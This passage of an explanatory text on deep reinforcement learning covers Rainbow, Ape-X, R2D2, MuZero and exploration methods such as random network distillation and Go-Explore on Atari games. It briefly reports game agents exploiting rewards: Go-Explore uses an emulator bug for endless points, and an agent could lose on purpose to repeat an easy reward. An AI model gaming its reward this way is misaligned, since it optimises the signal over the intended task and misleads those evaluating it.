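With $n$ at 3, ten updates are enough. But the rewards in between depend on what the agent did at the time, including random actions and choices it would no longer make. If it made a good move and then a blunder, the target can undervalue the good move. Hessel and colleagues tried 1, 3 and 5 steps in their combined agent. Both 3 and 5 worked well early in training, and 3 was best by the end.

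Distributional learning trains the network to predict the probabilities of different returns, whereas DQN predicts only the average. If one action always returns 5 and another returns 0 or 10 with equal chance, DQN's estimate for both is 5. C51, a distributional method, assigns a probability to each of 51 possible returns, spaced evenly from −10 to 10 in Hessel and colleagues' version. To form a target, it takes the predicted distribution for the next state, multiplies the returns by the discount factor, adds the reward, and spreads the resulting probabilities over the 51 fixed values. Training moves the current distribution towards this target.

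The agent still chooses the action with the highest average, so C51 doesn't make it cautious or risk-seeking. In the example, the agent would be indifferent between the two actions. Any improvement in play must come from learning better averages, perhaps because the fuller target gives the network more information about each situation.

### Rainbow and the removal tests

Hessel and colleagues combined these five changes with a sixth, Noisy Nets, in an agent called Rainbow. Noisy Nets replaces epsilon-greedy exploration with random noise in the network's weights. The network learns how much noise to keep, so the agent can explore more in some situations than in others.

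The table gives median scores on 57 games. The usual test starts each game with a random delay, while the harder one starts the agent from a point in a human expert's game. DQN's median is lower than the 93.5% it had in the shorter test because games could last up to 30 minutes and the comparison adds eight games to the original 49.

| Agent | Usual starts | Starts from human games |
|---|---|---|
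| DQN | 79% | 68% |
| Double DQN | 117% | 110% |
| DQN with Noisy Nets | 118% | 102% |
| Double DQN with prioritised replay | 140% | 128% |
| Double DQN with dueling network | 151% | 117% |
| Distributional DQN (C51) | 164% | 125% |
| Rainbow | 223% | 153% |

Rainbow matched DQN's final median score after 7 million of the 200 million frames that each agent trained on. But Rainbow's final median was almost a third lower when games started from positions taken from human play. The Atari emulator is deterministic, so an agent can do well partly by learning what works along its usual path through a game. Hessel and colleagues treat the gap between the two tests as a measure of how much an agent relies on this.

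They also trained six versions with one part removed. Removing prioritised replay or multi-step targets hurt the most, and the full agent did better than either of those versions on 53 of the 57 games. Removing distributional learning had the next largest effect. It made no visible difference for the first 40 million frames, but then the reduced agent fell behind, mainly on games where agents were already near or above the human level. Removing Noisy Nets lowered the median and caused large losses in several games, but slightly improved others. Removing the dueling network or Double DQN made little difference to the median, although each helped in some games and hurt in others.

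Those two parts had clearly helped when researchers added them to DQN, but a removal test measures only what a part adds when the other five are present. For Double DQN, Hessel and colleagues found a likely reason. Rainbow's predicted returns cannot exceed 10, while the actual returns were often higher, so the agent tended to underestimate values and had less need for a correction for overestimation. The same limit means that Rainbow could not have produced DQN's well-known value curve for Breakout, which rose from 17 to 23 as the ball broke through the wall.

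Which of Rainbow's parts matter also seems to depend on the benchmark. According to the book *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Obando-Ceron and Castro argued that smaller benchmarks can reveal different interactions between the parts.

### Ape-X: more play for one learner

Every agent in the table of median scores learned from a single stream of play. Ape-X (Horgan, Quan and colleagues, 2018, *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay*) separates playing from learning. In the main Atari experiment, 360 programs called actors each played their own copy of a game and sent their experience to a shared memory. A single learner trained the network on samples from this memory, and the actors fetched the network's latest weights every 400 frames, or about 2.8 seconds.

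Each actor kept its own exploration rate throughout training, ranging from a random action 40% of the time to one in about 1,500 decisions. Actors with low rates could get far into a game, while those with high rates kept supplying unusual situations. The actors also calculated an initial priority for every step they sent, so that the learner could pick out the useful ones.

Ape-X used Double DQN, a dueling network, three-step targets and prioritised replay, but neither C51 nor Noisy Nets. It had fewer parts than Rainbow and reached a median of 434%, but it trained on 22.8 billion frames per game. That is 12 years of continuous play, compared with 38 days for DQN and Rainbow. The actors produced about 12,500 steps a second and the learner processed about 9,700, so the learner used each step less than once on average, whereas DQN used each step about eight times.

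Horgan and colleagues tested why more actors helped. On six games, scores kept improving as the number of actors rose from 8 to 256, even though the learner made the same number of updates. One possible reason was that a memory of fixed size holds newer experience when more actors fill it. To test this, they ran 32 actors and stored every step eight times, so the experience in memory was as recent as with 256 actors. The scores were lower than with 256 actors, so recency alone could not explain the gain. Using only six exploration rates instead of the full range made the results slightly worse.

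Their explanation is that a single stream of play often leads an agent to settle for a mediocre strategy, and that many varied actors are more likely to find a better one. If so, the agent's behaviour changes as well as its score. The tests support the idea that varied experience matters, but they measure its effect by scores and don't identify the new strategies.

### R2D2: memory and full-sized rewards

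DQN's input is four images covering a fifth of a second. When two moments in a game produce the same four images, the agent must value its actions the same way in both, whatever happened before. R2D2, which Kapturowski and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, adds a recurrent layer to the Ape-X approach. At each step, this layer updates its internal state, a list of numbers, and carries it over to the next step. The agent can therefore respond differently to identical images depending on what it saw earlier.

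*Adaptive Trade-Offs in Off-Policy Learning* (2019), which reproduces R2D2's settings, puts a 512-unit recurrent layer between DQN's convolutional layers and a dueling network. The recurrent layer also receives the agent's last action and reward.

Memory makes experience replay harder. R2D2 trains on sequences of 80 steps, and most of these begin in the middle of a game, so the learner needs an internal state to start from. A state of all zeros would be wrong, because by mid-game the agent's state should reflect what has already happened. The learner could use the state the actor had at the time, but that state was calculated by an older version of the network. If that version recorded a collected key in one unit, and training has since moved this information to another unit, the current network will decode the stored state incorrectly. Replaying every game from the beginning would give the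 right state but would be much more cumbersome.

R2D2's remedy is burn-in. The learner first runs the current network over the 40 steps before the training sequence, uses them only to update the network's internal state, and then trains on the next 80 steps. The network has those 40 steps, or 2.7 seconds of play, to rebuild its state. It cannot recover earlier information unless the starting state already contains it.

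*Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* (2019) describes a later agent based on R2D2 that did no better with stored old states than when it started from zeros with burn-in. *Approximate information state based convergence analysis of recurrent Q-learning* (2023) reports that Kapturowski and colleagues found the mismatch shrank as they added actors, presumably because the replay memory then holds newer experience.

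R2D2 also stopped clipping rewards. It compresses the values that the network has to predict, using the function

$$h(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x)\left(\sqrt{|x|+1}-1\right) + 0.001x$$

This turns 10 into 2.3 and 1,600 into 40.6, so the network works with manageable numbers. To form a target, the learner converts the network's estimate for the next state back to points, adds the actual rewards, and compresses the total. Large rewards therefore remain larger than small ones. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost is again worth far more than two dots, so an agent has good reason to chase it.

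Memory and unclipped rewards give the clearest reason, of all the changes to DQN, to expect new kinds of behaviour, because memory affects what the agent can react to and unclipped rewards affect what it is trained to maximise. Bowling may be an example. Clipping gives a ball that knocks down one pin the same reward as a ball that knocks down ten. The human in Wang and colleagues' comparison averaged 161 points, while DQN and four improved versions, all trained on clipped rewards, averaged between 47 and 68. R2D2, which had memory and was trained on unclipped rewards, scored higher than the human.

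Clipping probably contributed to the earlier failures at Bowling, but R2D2 differed in other ways too. Its discount factor was 0.997 instead of 0.99, so a reward a minute away kept about 7% of its weight instead of 0.01%. It also had far more training. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) trained a smaller version on 200 million frames and reports that the original had about a hundred times as much training.

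Kapturowski and colleagues report that R2D2 quadrupled the previous best result on the 57 Atari games. With the same network design and settings, it also matched the best result on DMLab-30, a set of first-person tasks in three-dimensional worlds. Memory is useful in these tasks because the agent cannot see what is behind it.

The five Atari games on which R2D2 stayed below the human were Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall!, Private Eye, Skiing and Solaris. Wang and colleagues' scores show how little the earlier improvements had helped with them:

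| Game | Random play | Human | DQN | Dueling network with prioritised replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,753 | 0 | 0 |
| Pitfall! | −229 | 6,464 | −286 | 0 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 147 | 206 |
| Skiing | −17,098 | −4,337 | −13,062 | −19,950 |
| Solaris | 1,236 | 12,327 | 3,483 | 133 |

In Skiing and Solaris, the improved agent did worse than both DQN and random play. The main difficulty in the first three games is that the agent rarely finds a reward, and better value learning does little to help with that. DeepMind built Agent57 on R2D2 and added methods for exploring.

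### What the scores leave out

A large rise in a human-normalised score can correspond to a modest change in play. In the basketball game Double Dunk, Double DQN raised DQN's human-normalised score from 17% to 397%. On average, random play lost by 18.6 points, DQN by 18.1 and the human by 15.5, while Double DQN still lost by 6.3. Because the human was only about three points better than random play, a gain of about 12 points became a gain of 380 percentage points.

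Medians can also hide a collapse on a single game. When Wang and colleagues added prioritised replay to their dueling agent, its median score rose from 151.5% to 172.1%, but its Seaquest score fell from 50,254 to 932.

Very different ways of playing may produce the same score. In Tennis, where the score is again a margin, both of Wang and colleagues' agents with prioritised replay averaged 0.0, which was better than the human's −8.3 and about 154% on the human-normalised scale. An agent could average 0 by winning as many points as it loses, or by keeping the ball out of play so that nobody scores. In Pitfall!, random play lost points but the dueling agents averaged exactly 0, which suggests that they learned to avoid whatever costs points but never collected any treasure.

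## MuZero, 2019 and 2020: planning without being given the rules

By 2019, DeepMind had built AlphaZero, which needed a perfect simulator of its game to look ahead, and Atari agents such as R2D2, which had no simulator and never looked ahead. MuZero, which DeepMind presented in a preprint in November 2019 and in *Nature* in December 2020, learns a model of its game and uses it to look ahead.

AlphaZero's search used the rules to work out the position after each move, exclude illegal moves and recognise the end of a game. For Atari games, researchers had replaced the rules with networks that predict the next screen, but *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) reports that the resulting agents lagged behind well-tuned model-free ones, even in how much they learned from a given amount of play. Searching through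 whole screens takes too much computation. Errors also compound, because each predicted screen is the starting point for the next prediction. And the model uses most of its capacity on details that may have no effect on the game.

### One search in hidden states

MuZero has three functions, all of them neural networks:

$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t) \qquad\quad r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k) \qquad\quad p^k, v^k = f(s^k)$$

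The representation function $h$ turns recent observations into a hidden state, which is a large array of numbers. In Atari the input is the last 32 screens and the actions that led to them. The dynamics function $g$ takes a hidden state and a possible action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function $f$ gives move probabilities and a value for a hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does for a board position.

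A search starts from the hidden state for the current situation. Each simulation follows the most promising branches, chosen by nearly the same formula as in AlphaZero, until it reaches an action the search has not tried. Then $g$ computes the reward and the new hidden state, $f$ evaluates that state, and the program adds it to the tree. The search uses only hidden states and never generates a board or screen. After 800 simulations in a board game, or 50 in Atari, the program picks an action according to how often the search visited each one, plays it in the real game and starts a new search from the resulting observation.

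In Atari, rewards arrive during the game, so the search adds the predicted rewards along a path to the predicted value of its final state. Suppose one simulation tries "left", and the network predicts a reward of 10 and a value of 190 for the next state. With MuZero's discount factor of 0.997, the path is worth 10 + 0.997 × 190 = 199.4. The next simulation goes left and then up, with a predicted reward of 0 for the second action and a final value of 200. That path is worth 10 + 0.997² × 200 = 208.8, so the average for "left" is now 204.1. The selection formula needs values between 0 and 1, so MuZero rescales the averages using the lowest and highest values in the tree. If those are 150 and 250, the rescaled value of "left" is 0.54.

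### Training without a picture of the game

To train the three functions, MuZero takes a stretch of recorded play, encodes its first situation with $h$, and applies $g$ five times, using the actions the agent really took. It then compares its predictions at every step with the record:

$$l_t(\theta) = \sum_{k=0}^{5}\Big[\, l^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + l^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + l^p(\pi_{t+k}, p^k) \Big] + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

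The three terms in brackets measure the errors in the predicted reward, value and move probabilities (there is no reward to predict at $k=0$). Their targets are, in order, the actual reward $u$, the value target $z$ and the search probabilities $\pi$. In board games $z$ is the final result, and in Atari it is the next ten rewards plus the search's estimate of what follows. Apart from the learned model, the training cycle is much the same as AlphaZero's.

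No term in the training loss compares the hidden state with the board or screen, or the state that $g$ predicts with the one that $h$ would produce from the real situation a few steps later. If two screens always lead to the same rewards, values and good moves, the network can give them the same hidden state. Researchers call a model value-equivalent if it gives the right rewards and values, whatever else it leaves out. In *MuZero*, a DeepMind post, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020) give the analogy that knowing an umbrella will keep you dry is more useful than modelling the pattern of the raindrops.

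In Atari, the network has to discard a lot because the 32 colour screens contain about 885,000 numbers and the hidden state has only 9,216. In Go, the hidden state has over 92,000 numbers for a board of 361 points, so it can easily hold the whole position, although the loss does not require the network to keep it.

MuZero cannot look up the result of a hypothetical move, but it is given some information about the rules, so the words "without rules" in the title of DeepMind's post slightly overstate the case. It receives the list of legal moves in the real position but not in the hypothetical positions it searches. There it learns to give illegal moves a low probability, because they never occur in its training games. Its designers also wrote a separate encoding of moves for each board game, and in chess they gave it the last 100 positions so that it could predict draws correctly.

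### Results against AlphaZero and R2D2

MuZero matched AlphaZero's playing strength in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, where it used a smaller network for each evaluation (16 residual blocks instead of 20). Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest, without reporting a test, that each hidden state may carry forward the computation done for the one before it, so that positions deeper in the tree benefit from more processing.

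On the 57 Atari games, MuZero had higher median and mean human-normalised scores than R2D2, with about half as much play:

| Agent | Median | Mean | Frames per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ape-X | 434% | 1,696% | 22.8 billion |
| R2D2 | 1,921% | 4,025% | 37.5 billion |
| MuZero | 2,041% | 4,999% | 20 billion |
| LASER (model-free) | 431% | not given | 200 million |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 731% | 2,169% | 200 million |

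MuZero Reanalyze is a version of MuZero designed to learn from less play in the same number of training steps. It reruns the search on stored games with its latest network, which gives it better training targets without new games.

MuZero outscored R2D2 on 42 of the 57 games, but results on single games can depend heavily on the training run. The supplement to the *Nature* article, *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model*, gives the spread over ten runs. In Q\*bert, the mean was 237,394 and the standard deviation 193,266. The preprint lists MuZero's Q\*bert score as 72,276 and R2D2's as 408,850, so another run could have come much closer to R2D2. In Ms. Pac-Man, the mean was 210,060 with a standard deviation of only 15,521, and R2D2 scored 42,282, so that lead is secure. Search did not help in Montezuma's Revenge, where MuZero scored zero.

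Schrittwieser and colleagues also checked whether the improvement in Ms. Pac-Man came from the larger network. They trained a similar network for the same time with R2D2's Q-learning method and no search. This network reached R2D2's final score, far below MuZero's, so training on search results must account for most of the difference.

### Why extra search helped Go more than Atari

Once MuZero was fully trained, its designers varied its search time per move. In Go, its rating rose by more than 1,000 Elo points as this time increased from a tenth of a second to 50 seconds. Its improvement closely matched that of AlphaZero, which had the real rules, even though MuZero had trained with searches of about a tenth of a second and had been trained to predict only five moves ahead.

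In Atari, scores rose slightly as simulations per decision increased to about 100, then levelled off, and fell a little with much longer searches. MuZero still played well with a single simulation, which amounts to following its policy network without looking ahead. Schrittwieser and colleagues explain these results by suggesting that the model is presumably less accurate in Atari, and that by the end of training the policy network has already learned most of what search would find.

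Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, provide a way to separate the two. They trained MuZero on eight tasks: Ms. Pac-Man, a simplified version of it with varied mazes, the Atari game Hero, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9 × 9 board, and three tasks of controlling a simulated body. On every task except Go, they then let the trained agents search with the real simulator instead of the learned model. This should have helped a great deal if model errors were the main obstacle, but the median gain was only about two percentage points, even with 625 simulations.

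Ms. Pac-Man was the exception, with more than double the score. But the simulator contains information that no player has, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible, so some of that gain was unfair.

In another experiment, Hamrick and colleagues limited what the search was used for. They set full MuZero's score at 100% and that of an untrained policy at 0%, and took the median over all eight tasks:

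| Use of deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| None (one-step look-ahead for training targets) | 46.7% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Computing training targets | 68.5% |
| Both | 90.3% |
| Both, and choosing actions in the final test | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search therefore came during training. Only Go and Acrobot, one of the control tasks, gained strongly from search in the final test. Agents learned reasonably good policies in Sokoban and Go even when the search trees used in training were limited to two steps.

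This favours the second explanation for most of these tasks, that there was little left for search to find. Model errors matter more when searches become very large. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) found that more simulations kept improving play in 9 × 9 Go and in Gomoku, a game of getting five stones in a row. In Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, play got worse after several thousand simulations. In Pong, play didn't change because the agent already had almost the highest possible score.

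The length of a step probably matters too. In Guei and colleagues' Pong agent, a search of 50 simulations reached about 15 steps ahead on average. At 15 decisions a second, that is one second of play, whereas 15 moves in Go can settle a fight.

### What the hidden states contain

Training does not specify what MuZero's hidden states should represent, so researchers have had to examine trained agents to find out. In *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021), de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues used Mountain Car, a task simple enough to visualize, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Two numbers, the car's position and velocity, describe the situation completely. The researchers trained MuZero with a hidden state of four numbers and projected these onto three dimensions.

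The true situations formed a recognisable sheet in the hidden space, though it was bent and stretched. MuZero had recovered much of the task's structure from reward alone. The network also placed two situations far apart if the car needed a long detour to get from one to the other, even when they differed only slightly in position and speed.

But the states MuZero predicted did not match the states it encoded from observations. De Vries and colleagues took a successful run and encoded every observation with $h$. Then they encoded only the first observation and used $g$ to predict the later states from the same actions. The two paths went through different regions of the hidden space, and this happened repeatedly in other runs.

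The mismatch did less harm than one might expect. In a "blindfold" test, agents saw the real situation only at intervals and relied on their own predictions in between. All of them still solved the task with gaps of up to ten steps, although each agent was run only once. The prediction function can evidently work with two different codes for the same situation.

Guei and colleagues trained MuZero on Go, Gomoku and three Atari games together with a decoder, an extra network that reconstructs the board or screen from MuZero's hidden states. In the board games, the reconstructed stones were accurate for several moves ahead and blurry after 20. In the Atari games, the decoder had the most trouble with small moving objects. The ball in Breakout was missing even from reconstructions of the current screen.

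This agent averaged 359 points at Breakout, which is impossible without tracking the ball, so a ball missing from the picture does not mean the agent had lost track of it. The ball covers so few pixels that a decoder can leave it out and add little to its error. The clear boards are also weaker evidence than they look, because training the decoder and the model together pushes the hidden states to store the picture, which ordinary MuZero's training does not do.

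Guei and colleagues also looked at why MuZero plays well despite these errors. Its search relies on the average of many evaluations. In Go, some predicted values were too high and others too low, so the average over 15 or 30 steps was much more accurate than single predictions far ahead. In Pong, averaging made no difference, which suggests that the errors were mostly in the same direction, but the errors stayed within a limited range.

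Forcing the hidden states to resemble the real game has had little effect on playing strength. Hamrick and colleagues trained a version that also predicted observations. Its model was slightly more accurate, but the pattern of results was the same. De Vries and colleagues penalised the gap between imagined and observed states. This sped up learning in Mountain Car but had no effect in Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) proposes dividing the hidden state into separate slots for objects.

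### Games with chance

MuZero's dynamics function predicts one next state for each action, even if the action could have several outcomes in the real game. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) proved that such a model can still predict values one step ahead in a game with chance, since it only has to get the average value right.

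The obvious improvement is a model that draws its next state at random, as the game does, but MuZero's loss penalises such a model. Suppose an action leads with equal chance to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10. A perfect random model makes its own draw, which differs from the real outcome half the time, so its average squared error is half of 100, or 50. A model that always predicts a state worth 5 has an error of 25. Minimising the loss would therefore select the second model, even though the first is correct. Voelcker and colleagues show how to correct the loss for training the model, but they recommend learning the values by a separate, standard method. In their experiments, random models improved performance on some tasks.

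### Actions the agent would not choose

A value-equivalent model should predict the right return for any way of playing. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested this in *What model does MuZero learn?* on Cart Pole, Breakout and Lunar Lander. They trained 20 or 30 agents on each and compared the rewards the learned model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the real game gave.

The model was very accurate one or two steps ahead when the agent followed its own policy, but errors grew with every further step, even within the five or ten steps it was trained to predict. He and colleagues also tested the model on every possible sequence of four actions (eight in Cart Pole) from many situations. Its predictions were worse for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also misjudged the better policies that the same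 agents learned later. This limits what search can discover, because the model may undervalue a good strategy.

To see how much the model could do by itself, researchers gave all actions equal probability instead of using the policy network, and replaced the value network with random play inside the model. Search then worked to some extent in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. This was a severe test, since the search could look up to 128 steps ahead in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout, while the models had been trained on only ten and five steps. With the policy network restored, search improved on the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout.

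In both AlphaZero and MuZero, the policy network saves time by directing the search to plausible moves. Jinke He and colleagues conclude that in MuZero it also keeps the search among actions for which the model is reliable. In Cart Pole, they confirmed that searches guided by the policy network had smaller prediction errors than unguided ones.

The value network has a similar weakness. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced tree search with breadth-first search, which tries all actions equally, performance collapsed even with the real simulator. In Sokoban, five simulations are enough to try each action once and take the one with the highest value, but this did much worse than following the policy network. Since the simulator was exact, the values must have been wrong for states the agent rarely reached.

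These findings are consistent with MuZero's results in Go, where the search also follows the policy network and self-play supplies millions of games. He and colleagues did not test board games, and their agents were far smaller than DeepMind's, but their findings suggest a difference from AlphaZero that match results would not show. AlphaZero uses the rules of Go to get the correct position after any move, even one that no player has ever considered, while MuZero has to predict what follows such a move from games in which its own policies hardly ever played it.

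## From Montezuma's Revenge to Agent57, 2016 to 2020: exploring without reward and waiting for it

Better value estimates and learned models helped little in games where rewards are rare. MuZero scored zero at Montezuma's Revenge in 2019, as DQN had in 2015. Progress came mainly from giving agents an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, and later from letting them vary how far ahead they valued rewards. Agent57 did both in 2020 and became the first agent to outscore the reference human on all 57 Atari games.

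### Why random play finds so little

An epsilon-greedy agent depends on random actions to discover anything new. Ten right choices in a row, as in Blind Cliffwalk, come up about once in a thousand random attempts, but a hundred in a row only about once in $10^{30}$.

Real games are easier to explore at random because many different sequences of moves lead to the same place. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) report that a random player picks up the key in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge once every few hundred thousand steps, and leaves the room once every few million. An agent that played at random for all of DQN's 50 million decisions would probably find the key about a hundred times. Burda and colleagues therefore say that the early agents' failure to leave the first room was not necessarily a failure of exploration. Later agents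 with no special exploration method reliably averaged about 2,500 points.

In Montezuma's Revenge, each further reward is harder to find because the agent has to repeat everything that led to the last one before it can try something new. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) write in *Go-Explore* that the game requires precise sequences of hundreds of actions between rewards. Monte Carlo tree search scores 0 even when it can search in the game's own emulator.

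Pitfall! is even harder, with only 32 treasures in 255 rooms and many actions that lose a few points. Agents trained only on the game's rewards therefore learned to stand still or walk back and forth near the start.

### Counting visits to screens that never repeat

In a game with few possible situations, an agent could count its visits to each one and receive a bonus that shrinks as the count grows. Theorists had proved that a bonus proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of visits, limits how far an agent falls short of the best policy. This fails on Atari games because the same screen rarely occurs twice, so nearly every count is zero and every screen looks equally new.

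Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with an estimate that they call a pseudo-count. They trained a simple model to assign a probability to each screen, based on the screens the agent had seen so far. If the model gives the current screen probability $\rho$ (rho) before training on it once more, and $\rho'$ afterwards, the pseudo-count is

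$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

An unfamiliar screen changes the model much more than a familiar one does. Suppose the model assigns a screen a probability of 1% before updating on it. If the update raises the probability to 2%, the pseudo-count is about 1, and if it raises it only to 1.01%, the pseudo-count is about 99. The agent's bonus was $0.05/\sqrt{\hat N+0.01}$, which is about 0.05 in the first case and 0.005 in the second. A screen with a pseudo-count of zero gives a bonus of 0.5.

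The formula gives a meaningless result if training on a screen lowers the probability the model assigns to that screen. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), a follow-up that modelled the screens with neural networks, points out that the method depends on several such assumptions about its model.

Bellemare and colleagues checked the pseudo-counts in Freeway, a game where a chicken crosses a busy road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing and grew with later ones, even though the cars were in different places each time. But it was only a fraction of the true count, so it measures relative familiarity better than the actual number of visits.

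A version of Double DQN with the bonus learned within 50 million frames to travel through 15 of the 24 rooms in the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. One run consistently scored 6,600 points by 100 million frames, half the training DQN had. The bonus also led to quick progress in Venture, another game with few rewards.

### Predicting the output of a random network

Another way to measure novelty is to train a network to predict something and use its error as the bonus. Neural networks usually make smaller errors on inputs like those they have trained on, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar situation.

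If the bonus is based on errors in predicting the next screen, chance events also produce a bonus, and their errors never go away. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, because an agent in front of a television showing random static could collect a bonus forever without moving.

Burda and colleagues avoided this with random network distillation. One network, the target, has random weights that never change. A second network, the predictor, trains on the agent's screens to reproduce the target's output. The bonus for a screen $x$ is the squared difference between the two:

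$$\lVert \hat f(x) - f(x) \rVert^2$$

The target's output is meaningless, but it depends only on the current screen, so chance in what happens next cannot keep the error high.

"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" compared its bonus with one for errors in predicting the next screen, leaving the rest of the agent unchanged. The emulator used sticky actions, meaning that it sometimes repeated the agent's last action instead of carrying out the new one. At Montezuma's Revenge, the agent with the next-screen bonus ended up going back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary it could not predict whether one more step would take it across, so its prediction error stayed high, and so did its bonus. This agent scored 400 points, while the agent with random network distillation averaged 8,152 and an agent without a bonus averaged 2,497. All three learned by a policy-gradient method and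 trained for about 2 billion frames. At Pitfall!, none of them found a treasure.

An agent that received only the bonus, and none of the game's own rewards, still found more than half of the first level's rooms. It explored best when losing a game didn't cut off future bonuses. If it did, the agent had too much to lose from a risky jump towards a new room. Burda and colleagues did let losing cut off the game's own future rewards, because an agent could otherwise collect an easy reward near the start, lose on purpose and repeat this endlessly.

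Once the agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, the bonus also led it, in many cases, to keep interacting with dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge it jumped back and forth over a rolling skull, moved between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that the prediction error stays high at such moments because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. The bonus is enough to explain this behaviour, though an observer might take it for daring or play.

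Their best agents often found 22 of the 24 rooms but rarely finished the level. The level has four keys and six doors, and each key opens only one door. The last two doors lead to the final room, so the player has to save two keys for them and leave two easier doors closed, although opening those would earn points immediately. The bonus was too small to make up for those points, and the agent found this strategy only occasionally, by accident.

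### Go-Explore: returning before exploring

Ecoffet and colleagues argued that bonuses have two deeper faults. One, which they call detachment, can occur when an agent explores half of one maze, then drifts into another and explores all of it. By then the path back to the unfinished maze is familiar and earns no bonus, and the network may have forgotten the way.

Derailment happens when an agent tries to return to a promising place but its own random actions stop it from getting there. If the route takes 500 exact decisions and the agent acts at random 1% of the time, only 0.7% of attempts will be free of random actions.

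Go-Explore keeps an archive of the places it has reached. To decide whether two situations count as the same place, it shrinks the screen to 11 × 8 pixels in eight shades of grey. It then repeats a simple cycle:

1. It picks a place from the archive, preferring those that seem promising, such as ones it has rarely visited.
2. It returns there directly by loading a saved state of the emulator.
3. It takes up to 100 random actions, usually repeating the last one.
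4. It adds any new places to the archive, along with the actions that led to them. If it has found a higher-scoring or shorter way to a known place, it replaces the old one.

This phase uses no neural network. Even so, after 1.2 billion frames of Montezuma's Revenge, 57 of 100 runs had solved the first level. Since the moves were random, the results strongly support the idea that remembering states and returning to them matters more than choosing moves cleverly at the frontier.

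This phase produces a fixed list of actions, which fails as soon as anything in the game changes. A second phase therefore trains a network by ordinary reinforcement learning, with sticky actions. Training starts near the end of a recorded success. The starting point moves earlier each time the network scores at least as well as the recording from there, until the network can play from the beginning. With ten recordings, all five training runs succeeded, and the networks averaged 43,763 points.

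With information specific to the game (the character's position, the room, the level and the keys held), the average score rose to 666,474. These networks learned from recordings that ended with level 3, but solved 49.7 levels on average. Later levels are nearly identical to level 3, so the result shows that the networks could cope with small changes, but not that they could cope with new kinds of rooms.

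In Pitfall!, Go-Explore without the room number and the character's position reached 22 rooms and found no treasure, probably because different places in the game can look almost identical and the archive stored them as one. When Ecoffet and colleagues added that information, Go-Explore visited all 255 rooms, and the trained networks averaged 59,494 points.

Go-Explore also found a sequence of actions that triggers a bug, letting the player stay in the treasure room at the end of a level, where gems worth 1,000 points each keep appearing. In 51 of the 57 runs that solved the first level, the highest-scoring sequence used this bug, and the researchers removed such sequences before training the networks.

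Loading saved states is a big advantage over the other agents, and it led researchers to debate whether it should be allowed. Ecoffet and colleagues reply that many real applications train in a simulator anyway, and that only the final policy then needs to handle randomness. They also describe a case where their method would fail. If an agent has to cross a busy highway, the first phase will eventually find a path between the cars that works by luck. The archive keeps this path because it is shorter than the detour over a bridge, but no policy could repeat it reliably.

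In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) automatically adjusted how the screen was shrunk for each game. Without game-specific information, the trained networks now averaged 6,954 at Pitfall!, just above the human average of 6,464, and 43,791 at Montezuma's Revenge. They also introduced a version that uses a trained policy to return to the chosen place, so it needs no saved states and can handle randomness throughout training.

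### Never Give Up: novelty that starts afresh each game

Never Give Up, which DeepMind presented in February 2020, dealt with the fading of bonuses without saved states. Its bonus combines novelty within the current game with novelty over the whole of training. Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, define the agent's total reward as

$$r_t = r_t^{e} + \beta\, r_t^{i}, \qquad r_t^{i} = r_t^{\text{episodic}} \cdot \min\{\max\{\alpha_t, 1\},\, 5\}$$

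Here $r^e$ is the game's reward, $r^i$ is the bonus, and $\beta$ (beta) sets the bonus's weight. The factor $\alpha_t$, which comes from random network distillation, is 1 when the prediction error is average and increases by 1 for each standard deviation above that. A situation that is unusual in the agent's whole experience can therefore multiply the bonus by up to 5, but a familiar one never reduces it.

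The episodic part depends on a memory that is empty at the start of each game:

$$r_t^{\text{episodic}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_{i} K\big(f(x_t), f_i\big)} + 0.001}$$

The network $f$ turns the screen into a short list of numbers, and the sum runs over the most similar situations in memory. The similarity $K$ is 1 for an exact match and about 0.001 at the usual distance between neighbours. Ten exact matches give a bonus of 0.32, while ten neighbours at the usual distance give 9.9. The agent therefore gains little by staying where it is, but a room it has visited thousands of times in earlier games is still worth visiting once in a new one. This lets it keep passing through familiar rooms to reach places it has not explored.

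The network $f$ learns to predict from two consecutive screens which action the agent took between them. Pedestrians and traffic in a busy city would not help with that prediction, so training does not push $f$ to represent them, and an agent cannot earn a bonus by standing still and watching them.

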